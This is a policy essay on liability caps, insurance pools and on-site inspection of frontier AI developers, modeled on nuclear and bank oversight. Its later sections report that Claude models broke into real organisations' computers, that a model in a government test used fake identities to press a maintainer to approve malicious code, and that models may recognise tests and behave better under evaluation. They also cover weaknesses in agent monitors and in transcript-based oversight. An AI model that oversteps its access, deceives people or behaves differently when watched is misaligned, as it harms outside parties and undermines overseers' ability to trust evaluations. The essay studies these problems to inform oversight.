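Bankrupting a developer could also be unwise if the developer was close to an important safety advance, or if a less careful company would buy its technology. Friedman therefore considers making the rivals pay earlier and treating their payments as loans that the company at fault must repay. A company that caused a disaster would then be less likely to lose everything, but it would still have to repay its rivals.

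Either version would give developers a reason to monitor each other, as reactor owners do through their industry institute. Friedman notes that large law firms insure each other through mutuals even though they compete for clients. AI developers might find monitoring each other harder, because a useful inspection could reveal how a rival trains its next model. They might also fear that agreeing on safety practices would break competition law, so Friedman suggests an explicit exemption.

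Private insurance would cover only a small part of a developer's maximum liability under a $200 billion cap. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* estimates that insurers could cover one company for at most about $20 billion. The remaining $180 billion or so would have to come from developers, the government or both.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) outlines three layers of coverage, with private insurers paying first, an industry mutual second and the government last. It presents Price-Anderson as a precedent and describes it as having a third layer paid by the government, but the government has not provided such a layer for large reactors since the early 1980s.

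*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, also recommends a federal backstop modeled on Price-Anderson. Under its proposal, Congress would prepare the backstop now but introduce it in stages.

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* asks why taxpayers should bear the risk of a private technology that does not clearly provide a public good. Trout and colleagues answer that the government already bears this risk because it could not credibly refuse to help after a disaster. If it promised that help in advance, it could at least charge developers for it and demand security measures or greater openness in return. This is a good argument for charging developers before a disaster, but it does not require capping their liability.

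### Deciding which accidents count

Instruments can measure the radiation outside a plant after a nuclear accident, but AI has no equivalent measurement. Trout suggests defining a Critical AI Occurrence by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the type of threat (such as a biological weapon), or the people and things harmed.

The Future of Life Institute's bill defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion of property damage within a year, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. A computer worm that destroyed $900 million of equipment would fall below the property threshold, but it could still qualify if it also disrupted a power grid, because the infrastructure test has no minimum cost.

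The bill also adds up deaths caused by all of a developer's models over any twelve months. This would cover a dangerous product that kills people one at a time, but it could also cover one that makes people safer overall. Suppose 100 million people ask a model for medical advice, and its mistakes kill one in a million of them each year. Those 100 deaths would meet the threshold even if the model's good advice had saved thousands of others.

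Trout's definition has a different problem, because a single decision would trigger strict liability, the ban on suing other companies and the cap together. After a near miss that did $50 million of damage, victims would want these rules to apply so that they did not have to prove carelessness. After a $500 billion disaster, the developer would want the rules to apply because of the cap, while victims might prefer to prove carelessness and sue for the full damage.

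The Price-Anderson Act partly avoids this conflict. Its cap applies to every nuclear accident, and only the waiver of legal defenses depends on a formal declaration. Copying that arrangement for AI would require deciding which harms count as AI accidents, and AI may soon play some part in a great many accidents.

Friedman's proposal can use a purely financial trigger, such as insolvency or a court judgment above a fixed amount. This avoids disputes over the kind of technical failure, but a court must first find the developer liable. Under the Institute's bill, courts would also decide whether a harm was catastrophic, perhaps after years of litigation. An agency could decide sooner, as the NRC does, if it had technical staff and access to the developer's records.

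Lawmakers would also have to decide which companies the rules cover. Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* treats pool membership as a separate design question. The Institute's bill suggests covering companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run. A fixed threshold is easy to check but may soon miss dangerous systems, because better methods can produce the same abilities with less computing power. The NRC has a simpler task, since nobody can run a commercial reactor without its license.

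### Tracing the harm to a developer

After a reactor accident, people usually know which plant released the radiation, even if they struggle to prove that it made them ill. A person harmed by AI may not know that AI was involved. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a criminal who uses AI to steal someone's bank login, leaving the victim aware only that the money is gone.

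Even a victim who knows that AI was involved may face several possible defendants, each of whom could blame the others. For example, one company may have trained the original model, another may have adapted it for hospitals, and a hospital may have let it order drugs without a doctor's approval.

Trout proposes making the developer solely liable, arguing that developers can usually prevent such harm most cheaply, especially as models act with less human direction and developers know more about them than customers do. Victims would then not have to work out which company made the mistake. But the hospital in the example chose to remove the doctor's check, and protecting it from lawsuits would give it less reason to keep one.

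The Future of Life Institute's bill handles this better because it would make all the frontier developers that contributed to the harmful model jointly and severally liable, so a victim could collect the full amount from any of them. If a court awarded $5 billion and found one developer 70 percent responsible and another 30 percent, the victim could collect everything from the first, which could then recover $1.5 billion from the second. The hospital would not face strict liability under the bill, but victims could still sue it for negligence under existing law.

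The bill also bans contracts that make customers reimburse a frontier developer for its liability under the bill. Without this ban, a developer could use its bargaining power to pass the cost to hospitals and small software companies that cannot inspect the model.

Under any of these rules, victims would still have to prove that a particular model caused the harm, which would require records of what the model did and who was using it. Trout and colleagues note that insurers need similar logs to enforce exclusions for failures in another company's model. Strict liability would help victims much less if the developer had not kept those records or could withhold them.

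### Deliberate misuse and open-weight models

Nuclear operators can be liable for harm that other people cause if poor security made it possible. Kierans and colleagues argue that AI companies should be similarly responsible for misuse. But a nuclear operator can keep most people out of its plant, while an AI developer sells access to millions of customers it doesn't know. In November 2025, Anthropic reportedly caught Chinese state-backed hackers using its Claude model against dozens of targets. According to Trout and colleagues, the model did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work without human intervention.

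American courts might not hold a developer responsible for such attacks. They often excuse defendants who could not have foreseen the misuse, and some have protected gun manufacturers even when it was foreseeable. AI developers would struggle to argue that they could not foresee misuse, because many have publicly warned about it. Even so, van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to differ on whether developers are liable.

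Under strict liability, courts would not have to decide whether a developer's safeguards were reasonable. But a developer with excellent safeguards would have to pay when a determined attacker got past them. That may be acceptable if developers can bear the cost better than victims can. The attacker would still be the main cause of the harm, and neither a court award against the developer nor a higher insurance premium would deter a hostile government.

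Insurers dislike covering crime, partly because criminals change their methods and partly because insurance can attract them. A kidnapper, for example, may demand a larger ransom from an insured family. Developers' liability insurance is less likely to attract criminals, since most attackers would gain nothing from a policy that pays their victims, but criminals' changing methods would still be a problem. Existing policies also tend to exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure, so the mandate in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* would have to forbid such exclusions.

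Open-weight models fit the nuclear scheme worst because their developer, unlike a reactor's owner, cannot shut them down. Once a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy and run the model. Users can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw the copies or see what people do with them.

The Institute's bill would make the developer of an open-weight model strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years of the model's release, including those caused by models that others derived from it. It is unclear whether the five-year period limits liability, because the bill's general rule covers all catastrophic harm from frontier models and has no deadline. If courts read the period as a limit, developers of open-weight models would escape liability sooner than companies that kept control of their models.

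In either case, insurers could receive claims long after they had set the premium. Victims could sue up to six years after they discovered an injury, or reasonably should have, so a claim could arrive more than a decade after the release. Van der Merwe and colleagues mention a proposal to require catastrophe insurance before a developer releases weights. This requirement would at least make someone assess the danger while the release could still be stopped. But it might also end most open releases of powerful models and the outside research that open weights allow.

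### Losses in many places at once

A reactor accident does most of its damage around one plant, and the other reactors can usually keep running and earning money. AI losses could be more widespread. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of business deployments. A fault in one widely used model could therefore harm thousands of businesses on the same day.

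One AI fault could lead to claims on thousands of separate policies, which would be especially hard for insurers that cover the businesses using AI. CSIS compares this kind of disaster to terrorism or a pandemic. Making the developer liable would collect the claims in one place but would not reduce the total. An industry fund could then help, as long as the other developers were still able to pay.

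After an AI disaster, other developers might not be able to help pay the damages. Developers use similar methods, so the same attack may defeat the safeguards on several companies' models. If one attack hit three of five developers, only two could contribute without facing claims of their own. A disaster could also frighten customers and investors away from the whole industry just as the payments came due. Reactor owners face a milder version of this problem because people still need electricity after an accident.

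The fund might never cover some of the largest costs. Trout and colleagues estimate that the September 11 attacks cost about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, with only $56 billion of that from loss of life and property. Most of the rest came from people and businesses changing their behavior out of fear. American injury law deals poorly with losses that don't involve physical injury or property damage, so even unlimited liability would leave much of the harm from an AI disaster uncompensated.

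An American liability cap also would not necessarily bind foreign courts. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* describes a hypothetical company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open American model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, local courts may know how to treat the company that deployed it, but the American developer's responsibility is unsettled. Price-Anderson brings claims from a nuclear accident into one federal court, which can divide the fund fairly. An AI disaster could lead to lawsuits in many countries at once, and foreign victims might find the fund empty by the time they won.

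### Harms too large to compensate

The nuclear cap limits what companies pay but not the damage an accident can do, as Kierans and colleagues point out. The gap could be much wider for AI. Experts fear that AI could help someone cause a pandemic, for example, and Friedman cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. A $200 billion cap would cover 1.25 percent of that. If a disaster killed a million people, the same cap would provide $200,000 per death, compared with the $5 million per death that the Congressional Budget Office used in its study of nuclear accidents.

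Removing the cap would not solve this, because no developer could pay $16 trillion, and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction. Weil argues in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* that ordinary damages cannot deter harms too large for a developer to pay.

Weil proposes holding developers liable for the risk of a catastrophe before it happens, while courts can still make them pay. If a small accident showed that a developer had been risking a much larger one, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. Suppose a developer's practices create a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $1 billion a year. The same practices create a 1 in 10 yearly chance of a $100 million accident. To make the developer bear the whole expected loss from the catastrophe, a court would have to award $10 billion in punitive damages for each smaller accident.

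The example also shows why the remedy is difficult. The punitive damages are 100 times the compensation, and Trout warns that such awards might violate the constitutional guarantee of due process. Judges and juries would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that had never happened. If the true chance were 1 in 100,000, the correct award would be $1 billion instead of $10 billion. Some catastrophes might also happen without a smaller accident beforehand as a warning.

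Developers would pay Trout's risk-based fee even if no accident had happened. With the same numbers, a fee of $1 billion a year would cover the expected loss, and a developer that halved the risk would save $500 million a year. But the experts in the survey would be about as uncertain as a jury. The Bayesian Truth Serum can reward them for saying what they believe, but their estimates may still be wrong because nobody has seen such an event.

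Trout accepts that the government could not pay for an existential disaster either, so the fee would work as a tax on risk, not as insurance. That is a reasonable use for the fee, but it is hard to see what a cap would add, since the fee has to reflect the damage above the cap to work.

### The case for a cap

Trout argues that a cap would do little harm because a company's ability to pay already limits its liability. A high enough cap, combined with compulsory insurance, could even give a company more to lose. The argument is correct for small developers but not for very large ones.

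The table shows how much each developer would save per year by halving an assumed 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The last column also assumes that insurers could cover the full $200 billion and set premiums that exactly match the risk.

| Developer's total worth | No cap | $200 billion cap | Cap with full insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $25 million | $25 million | $100 million |
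| $2 trillion | $500 million | $100 million | $100 million |

The cap makes no difference to the smaller developer, and full insurance gives it four times as much reason to be careful. The cap removes 80 percent of the larger developer's incentive to be careful. Trout's condition is that the cap should be well above what the liable companies can pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* found in mid-2025 that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars and a market value in the trillions. A $200 billion cap would not meet Trout's condition for companies of that size.

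The benefit to the smaller developer is also less certain than the table suggests. If insurers could provide only $20 billion, the developer would have $70 billion at stake, including its own $50 billion, and halving the risk would save it $35 million a year. That is still more than $25 million, but the increase comes from the insurance and would be the same without a cap.

Large companies might avoid some liability by developing AI in a subsidiary with few assets, as some reactor owners do with their plants. Under the Institute's bill, a parent company would be liable if it exercised day-to-day authority over AI development, but a passive investor would not. Parent companies would therefore have a reason to stay out of safety decisions, which could be bad if the parent was more cautious than its subsidiary.

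Trout also argues that insurance would cost too much without a cap. But lawmakers can limit how much insurance a company must buy without limiting what it owes. Most American states have this kind of rule for drivers. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that insurers usually want a cap on their own liability, and an ordinary policy limit provides one. A developer could carry the $2 billion policy proposed in 2025 and remain liable for any damages above that amount.

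A third argument is that raising the cap far above $200 billion would make companies do less without making them more careful. Trout offers no measurements to support the figure. Doing less, such as delaying a model or keeping it away from the power grid, may also be the right response to a serious danger. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* itself suggests that competition makes developers deploy their systems faster and more widely than is good for society.

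The better defense of a cap is that AI may bring large benefits that developers cannot charge for, such as medical discoveries that other companies build on. Unlimited strict liability could discourage valuable work because a developer would pay for all the harm but receive only part of the benefit. A cap is a poor way to correct this because it helps almost only those companies whose models might do more than $200 billion of damage. A research grant or tax credit could reward the benefit directly.

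A limit makes more sense for what a developer owes for disasters its rivals cause. A careful company cannot fully control another company's mistakes, and an open-ended duty to pay for them might drive it out of the industry. Lawmakers could cap each developer's contribution to a shared fund at $3 billion, for example, and leave it fully liable for disasters it caused itself, whereas the nuclear scheme limits both amounts.

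### Whether insurers could tell who is careful

All the insurance proposals depend on insurers recognizing danger and rewarding companies that reduce it. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers can do this. Their main evidence comes from cyber insurance, where attackers and technology change too quickly for past claims to predict future losses reliably. As *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes their argument, insurers would struggle to judge how safe a particular developer was and would set prices mainly by its size and the industries it served.

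Such prices would do little to reward safety work. Insurers might also find it cheaper to reduce lawsuits than to reduce harm. Under negligence law, for example, they could advise a developer not to write down its concerns about a model, because victims might use them in court. Strict liability would make this tactic less useful, since victims would not need to prove what the developer had known.

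The current insurance market supports the skeptics. CSIS reports that state regulators approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from business policies. Specialist AI policies provide at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, and OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, less than a sixth of the $2 billion that would be required.

According to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), insurers traditionally look for losses that happen by chance, have a known maximum and can be covered at a price customers will accept. CSIS cites a 2025 assessment in which generative AI failed outright on three tests: the maximum possible loss, the frequency of losses and how much insurers can learn about their customers. A policy limit solves the problem of maximum loss for the insurer but would leave the other two, which matter more for safety.

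Trout replies that insurers can require good practices even when they cannot price them. Cyber insurers, for instance, may refuse to cover a company that protects its accounts with passwords alone. Trout also argues that crude premiums could slow a reckless race by making large-scale development more expensive, and that a mutual could borrow engineers from its members to judge technical risks. These answers are sensible, but only the required practices and the borrowed engineers would help insurers tell a careful developer from a careless one of the same size.

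The premiums would certainly be large enough for developers to notice. Insurers told Trout they might charge 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, and might not offer any above $500 million. At 10 percent, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year. A nuclear site pays about 0.2 percent. The difference reflects both how dangerous insurers think AI is and how little they know about it, so a developer might have to spend heavily on safety before its premium fell.

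Experience may not close this gap for AI as it did for fire and car insurance. Trout and colleagues report that the length of tasks AI agents can complete on their own is doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, it would grow eightfold during a one-year policy. They want insurers to test the systems directly and repeatedly. They also suggest that the government share summary scores from its classified tests of dangerous abilities.

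Insurance also depends on liability law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a state report, argues that insurance without liability will probably not make companies pay for the harm they cause. If courts rarely hold developers responsible, a $2 billion liability policy will rarely pay out, and its insurer will have little reason to examine the models closely. Friedman makes the same point about the shared fund, which would never be needed if nobody won a case against the first company.

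Under negligence law, a mutual of five developers could also have a reason to keep the industry's safety standard low, because courts judge a company partly by what others in its industry do. If one member invented a better safeguard, the others might look careless for not using it, and the mutual could have to pay the claims against them. Strict liability would reverse this incentive, because the mutual would pay for the harm whether or not its members had followed common practice.

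## What would on-site inspection of an AI company involve?

An inspector at an AI company would spend most of their time reading records of what the company's models had done, watching managers decide how to use new models, and repeating safety tests, with little walking around. At least one large developer already keeps many of the records an inspector would need. But government inspectors have no standing right to see them, and there is no agreed standard for judging whether what they find is safe enough.

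### Supervision, with or without an office

Bank regulators call this kind of oversight supervision. Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* describes it as combining two powers. Supervisors can get private information without opening a formal investigation, for example by reading internal documents, sitting in on meetings and interviewing staff. They can also decide for themselves how to respond, from giving informal advice to delaying a product.

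Wills proposes that the law forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer accepts supervision. Supervisors would start with regular reports and ask for more where something worried them. At first they might mainly pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious danger, they could require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke the developer's license. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the law should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. Supervision fits that approach because a supervisor assigned to a company can follow it from one model to the next.

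Wills's longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, recommends supervision only when no other kind of regulation would work, the goal matters more than the danger of giving officials so much discretion, and supervision could achieve the goal.

Other supporters point to features that frontier AI shares with banking and nuclear power. In all three, they argue, the stakes are high enough to justify the expense, and conditions change too quickly for an annual inspection. The companies are also hard to understand from outside, and they can learn to satisfy fixed reporting rules without becoming safer. Each industry also has few plants or companies to inspect. The United States has 54 nuclear plants and had eight bank groups under the Federal Reserve's fullest supervision in 2014, while supporters count only three to six American companies at the AI frontier.

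The hardest of Wills's conditions to meet is that supervision must be able to achieve its goal. Unlike banks and reactors, AI has no accepted measures of risk. Supporters reply that this favors flexible supervisors over fixed rules, and they are right that fixed rules would soon be out of date. But without accepted measures, outsiders also find it hard to tell a supervisor with good judgment from one who defers to the company. Bank regulators partly deal with this problem by examining the same issue at several banks at once. Comparing five AI companies' monitoring systems would at least show which was the weakest.

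Supporters of continuous supervision also think the image of a resident inspector puts too much emphasis on having an office on site. One American bank regulator keeps examiners permanently at large banks, while British regulators usually do not. Supporters think it matters more that supervisors have wide access to information and study one company for years. Two resident inspectors worked at the Davis-Besse plant and still did not recognize the signs of corrosion, which supports this view.

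An office has some advantages, though. Employees can raise a concern in person, and an inspector may overhear people discussing a problem that nobody would put in a report. Some work should also happen on the company's premises for security, because taking a copy of a model's weights back to a government building would give thieves a second place to steal them from.

### The inspector's rounds

The table matches what a resident inspector checks at a reactor with the nearest equivalent at an AI company.

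| At a reactor | At an AI company | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Control room | Decisions about internal deployment, and monitoring of AI agents at work | Yes, at Anthropic |
| Operators' logbook | Records of what models did | Yes, in enormous numbers |
| Maintenance records | Records of changes to training and safeguards | Partly, with no common format |
| Tests of safety equipment | Safety evaluations of models | Yes, but without agreed methods |
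| Guards, fences and locks | Protection of model weights and isolation of risky tests | Yes, at Anthropic |
| Corrective-action file | Incident reports and lists of repairs | Partly, and the company largely decides what to include |
| Limits in the license | Safety limits set by a regulator | No |

Resident inspectors visit the control room because a reactor is most dangerous while it is running. The nearest equivalent at an AI company is internal deployment, when managers let staff and software agents use a new model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes a review before internal deployment. In mid-July only the company's own staff could use its most capable model, so an inspector who waited for a public release would have missed it. An inspector with access could attend the review, ask what the tests had found and note who disagreed with the decision.

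Once the model was in use, the inspector would examine how the company monitored it. Anthropic runs software that scans its agents' activity, mostly after the fact, and other software that blocks some actions. These systems can fail too. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the nonprofit evaluators METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors its internal agents. OpenAI said it had fixed the ones that affected systems in use, but METR had not verified the repairs, which a resident inspector could have done.

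An AI company's equivalent of a logbook is its transcripts, which record a model's instructions, reasoning and actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows that transcripts are useful but hard to search. In July the company scanned about 141,000 of them and disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computers. In August, while gathering material for METR, it came across a set of transcripts it had overlooked, which contained a fourth incident, from January. The company found this incident because it was preparing to show its records to an outsider, which suggests that inspection can help even when the inspector finds nothing.

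Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. An automatic first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found no further incidents as serious as the four. People could not have done this alone. An inspector who read one transcript a minute for eight hours a day, 230 days a year, would read about 110,000 a year. Reading the flagged transcripts would take 83 inspectors a year, and reading all 481 million would take more than 4,000.

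Inspectors would need AI to search the records, and they should not rely only on a model made by the company under inspection. They could run a rival's model on a sample of the records and compare the results. They could also hide known examples of bad behavior among the transcripts and count how many the company's model missed.

Maintenance records have a less obvious equivalent. Training changes how a model behaves, so an inspector would want to know what the company changed, why, and who approved it. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, lists several lapses that Anthropic disclosed in August. The company had trained directly on misaligned behavior during a production run, and agents with unrestricted access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring. It had also let grading during training affect the reasoning that models write out before they answer. A model may then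 learn to write reasoning that scores well, which makes the transcripts less reliable as evidence. An inspector's main job would be to check whether this self-reported list was complete.

Kierans and colleagues want companies to record each decision to accept a risk and the reasons for it. They cite research on Japan before the Fukushima disaster, where formal compliance procedures let officials overlook uncomfortable facts. With such a record, an inspector could ask the person who accepted a risk whether the reasons still held.

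A company's corrective-action file would show whether it had learned from its mistakes. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes Anthropic made after the cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic blamed the incidents on poor operational security and two tendencies in its models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both tendencies in earlier reports on its models. A nuclear inspector who saw a known fault recur would ask what the company had done about it the first time.

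### Staffing for five companies

There are roughly five frontier developers, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan 2026). The table shows how many full-time inspectors they would need at three levels of staffing. It assumes each inspector costs $500,000 a year, including support and a salary that is unusually high for government work.

| Staffing level | Per company | Five companies | Yearly cost |
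|---|---|---|---|
| NRC resident inspectors | 2 | 10 | $5 million |
| METR's team at Anthropic from October 2026 | 6 | 30 | $15 million |
| Federal Reserve examiners at the largest banks, 2014 | 15–20 | 75–100 | $37.5–50 million |

Khan reads a draft House bill as implying about $100 million a year for the government's AI testing center. Even the largest team would cost at most half that amount, and recruiting its members would be harder than funding it.

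Two inspectors per company would probably be too few. The NRC's resident inspectors rely on visiting specialists, and an AI inspector would need similar help with computer security, biology, training methods and the design of safety tests. Adding 20 shared specialists would bring a program modeled on the NRC's to 30 people and $15 million a year.

The banking version would provide far more inspection time than the nuclear version. Fifteen to twenty people working 1,800 hours a year each would spend 27,000 to 36,000 hours at one company. Before the 2026 cuts, the NRC planned about 2,000 hours of baseline inspection a year for a site with two reactors. A large team also copes better with turnover. If examiners have to move after five years, a team of 20 can replace four a year, while a team of two loses half its experience each time someone leaves.

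The NRC saw little need for inspectors at night, but AI agents can work at any hour, so inspection of AI companies would have to cover nights too. Keeping one inspector on watch at all times takes five or six people, so covering five companies would take 25 to 30. A cheaper option would be to send automatic alerts to an inspector on call, through a system the company could not switch off.

A sensible first step might be six inspectors per company and 20 shared specialists, for a total of 50 people at a cost of $25 million a year. That would cover the main subjects at each company without hiring 100 experts at once.

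### No agreed standard

NRC inspectors compare what they see with the plant's license. Davis-Besse had a known leak limit, although it was too loose to reveal the corrosion. Khan finds no agreed way to measure loss of control over an AI system or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Even tests of whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons lack agreed methods.

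In the meantime, developers write their own safety frameworks. An auditor can check whether a company has followed its framework, but not whether following it makes the company safe. The company can also revise the framework. Anthropic's August report lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since its previous report. They may be better, but no regulator had to approve them.

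Without an agreed measure of risk, inspectors would struggle to say how serious a fault was. Suppose the monitoring of a company's agents failed for about a tenth of a year, as the diesel generator did in the earlier example. One expert might think that a full year without monitoring would raise the chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 500, while another might say 1 in a million. The increase from this fault would be a tenth of that, 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 10 million. On the NRC's scale, the fault would be rated red, the most serious, using the first expert's estimate and green, the least serious, using the second's.

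Defining an incident could also take years. Khan points out that in 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, and that four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable attack.

Inspectors could do useful work before anyone agreed on a standard. They could start by checking facts, such as whether the monitor was running, whether the company had performed the tests it described, and whether former employees could still access the model weights. These checks don't require a theory of how AI might cause a catastrophe, and the results would help a regulator write better standards later.

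### Fast change and scarce expertise

A reactor stays in one place and changes slowly, whereas an AI company's staff may work from home, its models run in distant data centers, and an agent may work on many computers at once. An inspector would therefore need a company account more than physical access to the building. The NRC's rule, which gives inspectors the same access as regular plant employees, would be too imprecise because AI companies can keep their most valuable research secret from most of their own staff. The law would have to specify whose access the inspector gets, such as that of a senior safety researcher.

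An inspector's knowledge of an AI company would also go out of date quickly, whereas an NRC resident who has learned a plant can use that knowledge for the rest of the posting. Anthropic's August report covered its models as of July 15, 2026. METR published reviews of two of the report's sections 14 and 16 weeks after that date, on October 20 and November 5, when Anthropic had already released a newer model. METR estimates that scores on Anthropic's main measure of model ability are now rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. At that rate, models improve about as much in 16 weeks as they used to in seven months.

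Few people have the skills for the job, and many of them work for the companies they would inspect. Khan thinks a credible government evaluator would have to hire from those companies, so rules on conflicts of interest and on how soon people can go back are important. Faster hiring would not close the pay gap between government and industry. Training assessors would also take time, as it did for the first NRC resident inspectors. Still, Khan suggests that because there are only about five developers, government assessors might be quicker to set up and more independent than a new industry of private auditors.

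### Models that recognize a test

Unlike a diesel generator, which works the same way whether or not an inspector is watching, an AI model may behave better in a test than in ordinary use if something reveals that it is being tested. A good result in such a test is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic acknowledges in its report that this evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that a new Claude model usually considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation.

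The opposite mistake, taking a real environment for a simulation, can also be dangerous. In the four cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic had told Claude that it was working in a simulation without internet access, but because of a configuration error, the computers it broke into were real. Even a model that would never knowingly attack a real company might do so if it believed it was in a simulation.

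Inspectors could rely less on staged tests and more on transcripts of the model's ordinary work, which the company already collects. They could create new tests from some of these transcripts by changing one detail, such as whether a safeguard was switched off. These tests would be more realistic, but a model might still notice the change. Immediate access denies nuclear managers advance warning of an inspection, but an AI model could still recognize the inspectors' tests even if the company let them in at once.

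### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR has come closest to this kind of inspection. Its October 2025 *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* drew on both the public and the unredacted drafts of that report. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR studied the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part voluntarily.

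In October 2026 METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assesses Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the Risk Report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

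The internal report included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, which led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. So even limited access changed an outsider's view of an important safeguard. But the reviewers could assess only what the company had chosen to write down, and the NRC's inspector at Three Mile Island was in a similar position just before the accident. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review, although it did neither and METR did not change any of its conclusions.

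METR got much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and examined data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Their work took a little over a quarter of the time two resident inspectors would spend there in a year. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

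This access revealed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was speeding up the company's research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

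The public could not check this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the evidence could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate concern, and a government inspector would have to protect the same secrets. But a regulator could keep the full report and decide for itself what to publish. Khan similarly proposes that companies file confidential, unredacted copies of their own safety reports with the government.

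METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making its models more capable, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through. METR said that it might lose future access to companies if it criticized the redactions. Federal rules guarantee NRC resident inspectors access to plants, so they can criticize a plant without that risk.

METR's staff are not bound by the NRC's conflict rules. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and assigned a colleague with no conflict to review the person's work. Federal law would have barred an NRC inspector in the same position from working on matters affecting the company during the talks.

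Anthropic has since changed the arrangement, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR staff would get access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and a workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the evaluators' conclusions but can still require some redactions.

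Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has too few staff, has close social ties to AI companies, and has only authority that Anthropic could take away. The point about authority is the strongest, because more staff and stricter conflict rules would improve METR's work but would not let it make Anthropic fix anything or stop the company from withdrawing its access.

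### How far government testing goes

Governments have more authority than METR but see less of what happens inside the companies. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models before release, but developers take part voluntarily, and an executive order of June 2026 kept to that approach. CAISI also has no permanent basis in law, so it has nothing like the NRC's guaranteed access to nuclear plants.

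The UK AI Security Institute's work shows that government tests can find serious problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately connected the model to the internet, and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In nine of 43 attempts, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations. In one case, according to Bot Mutiny, it used fake identities to press a software maintainer to approve malicious code. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests, and government inspectors would need safety rules of their own.

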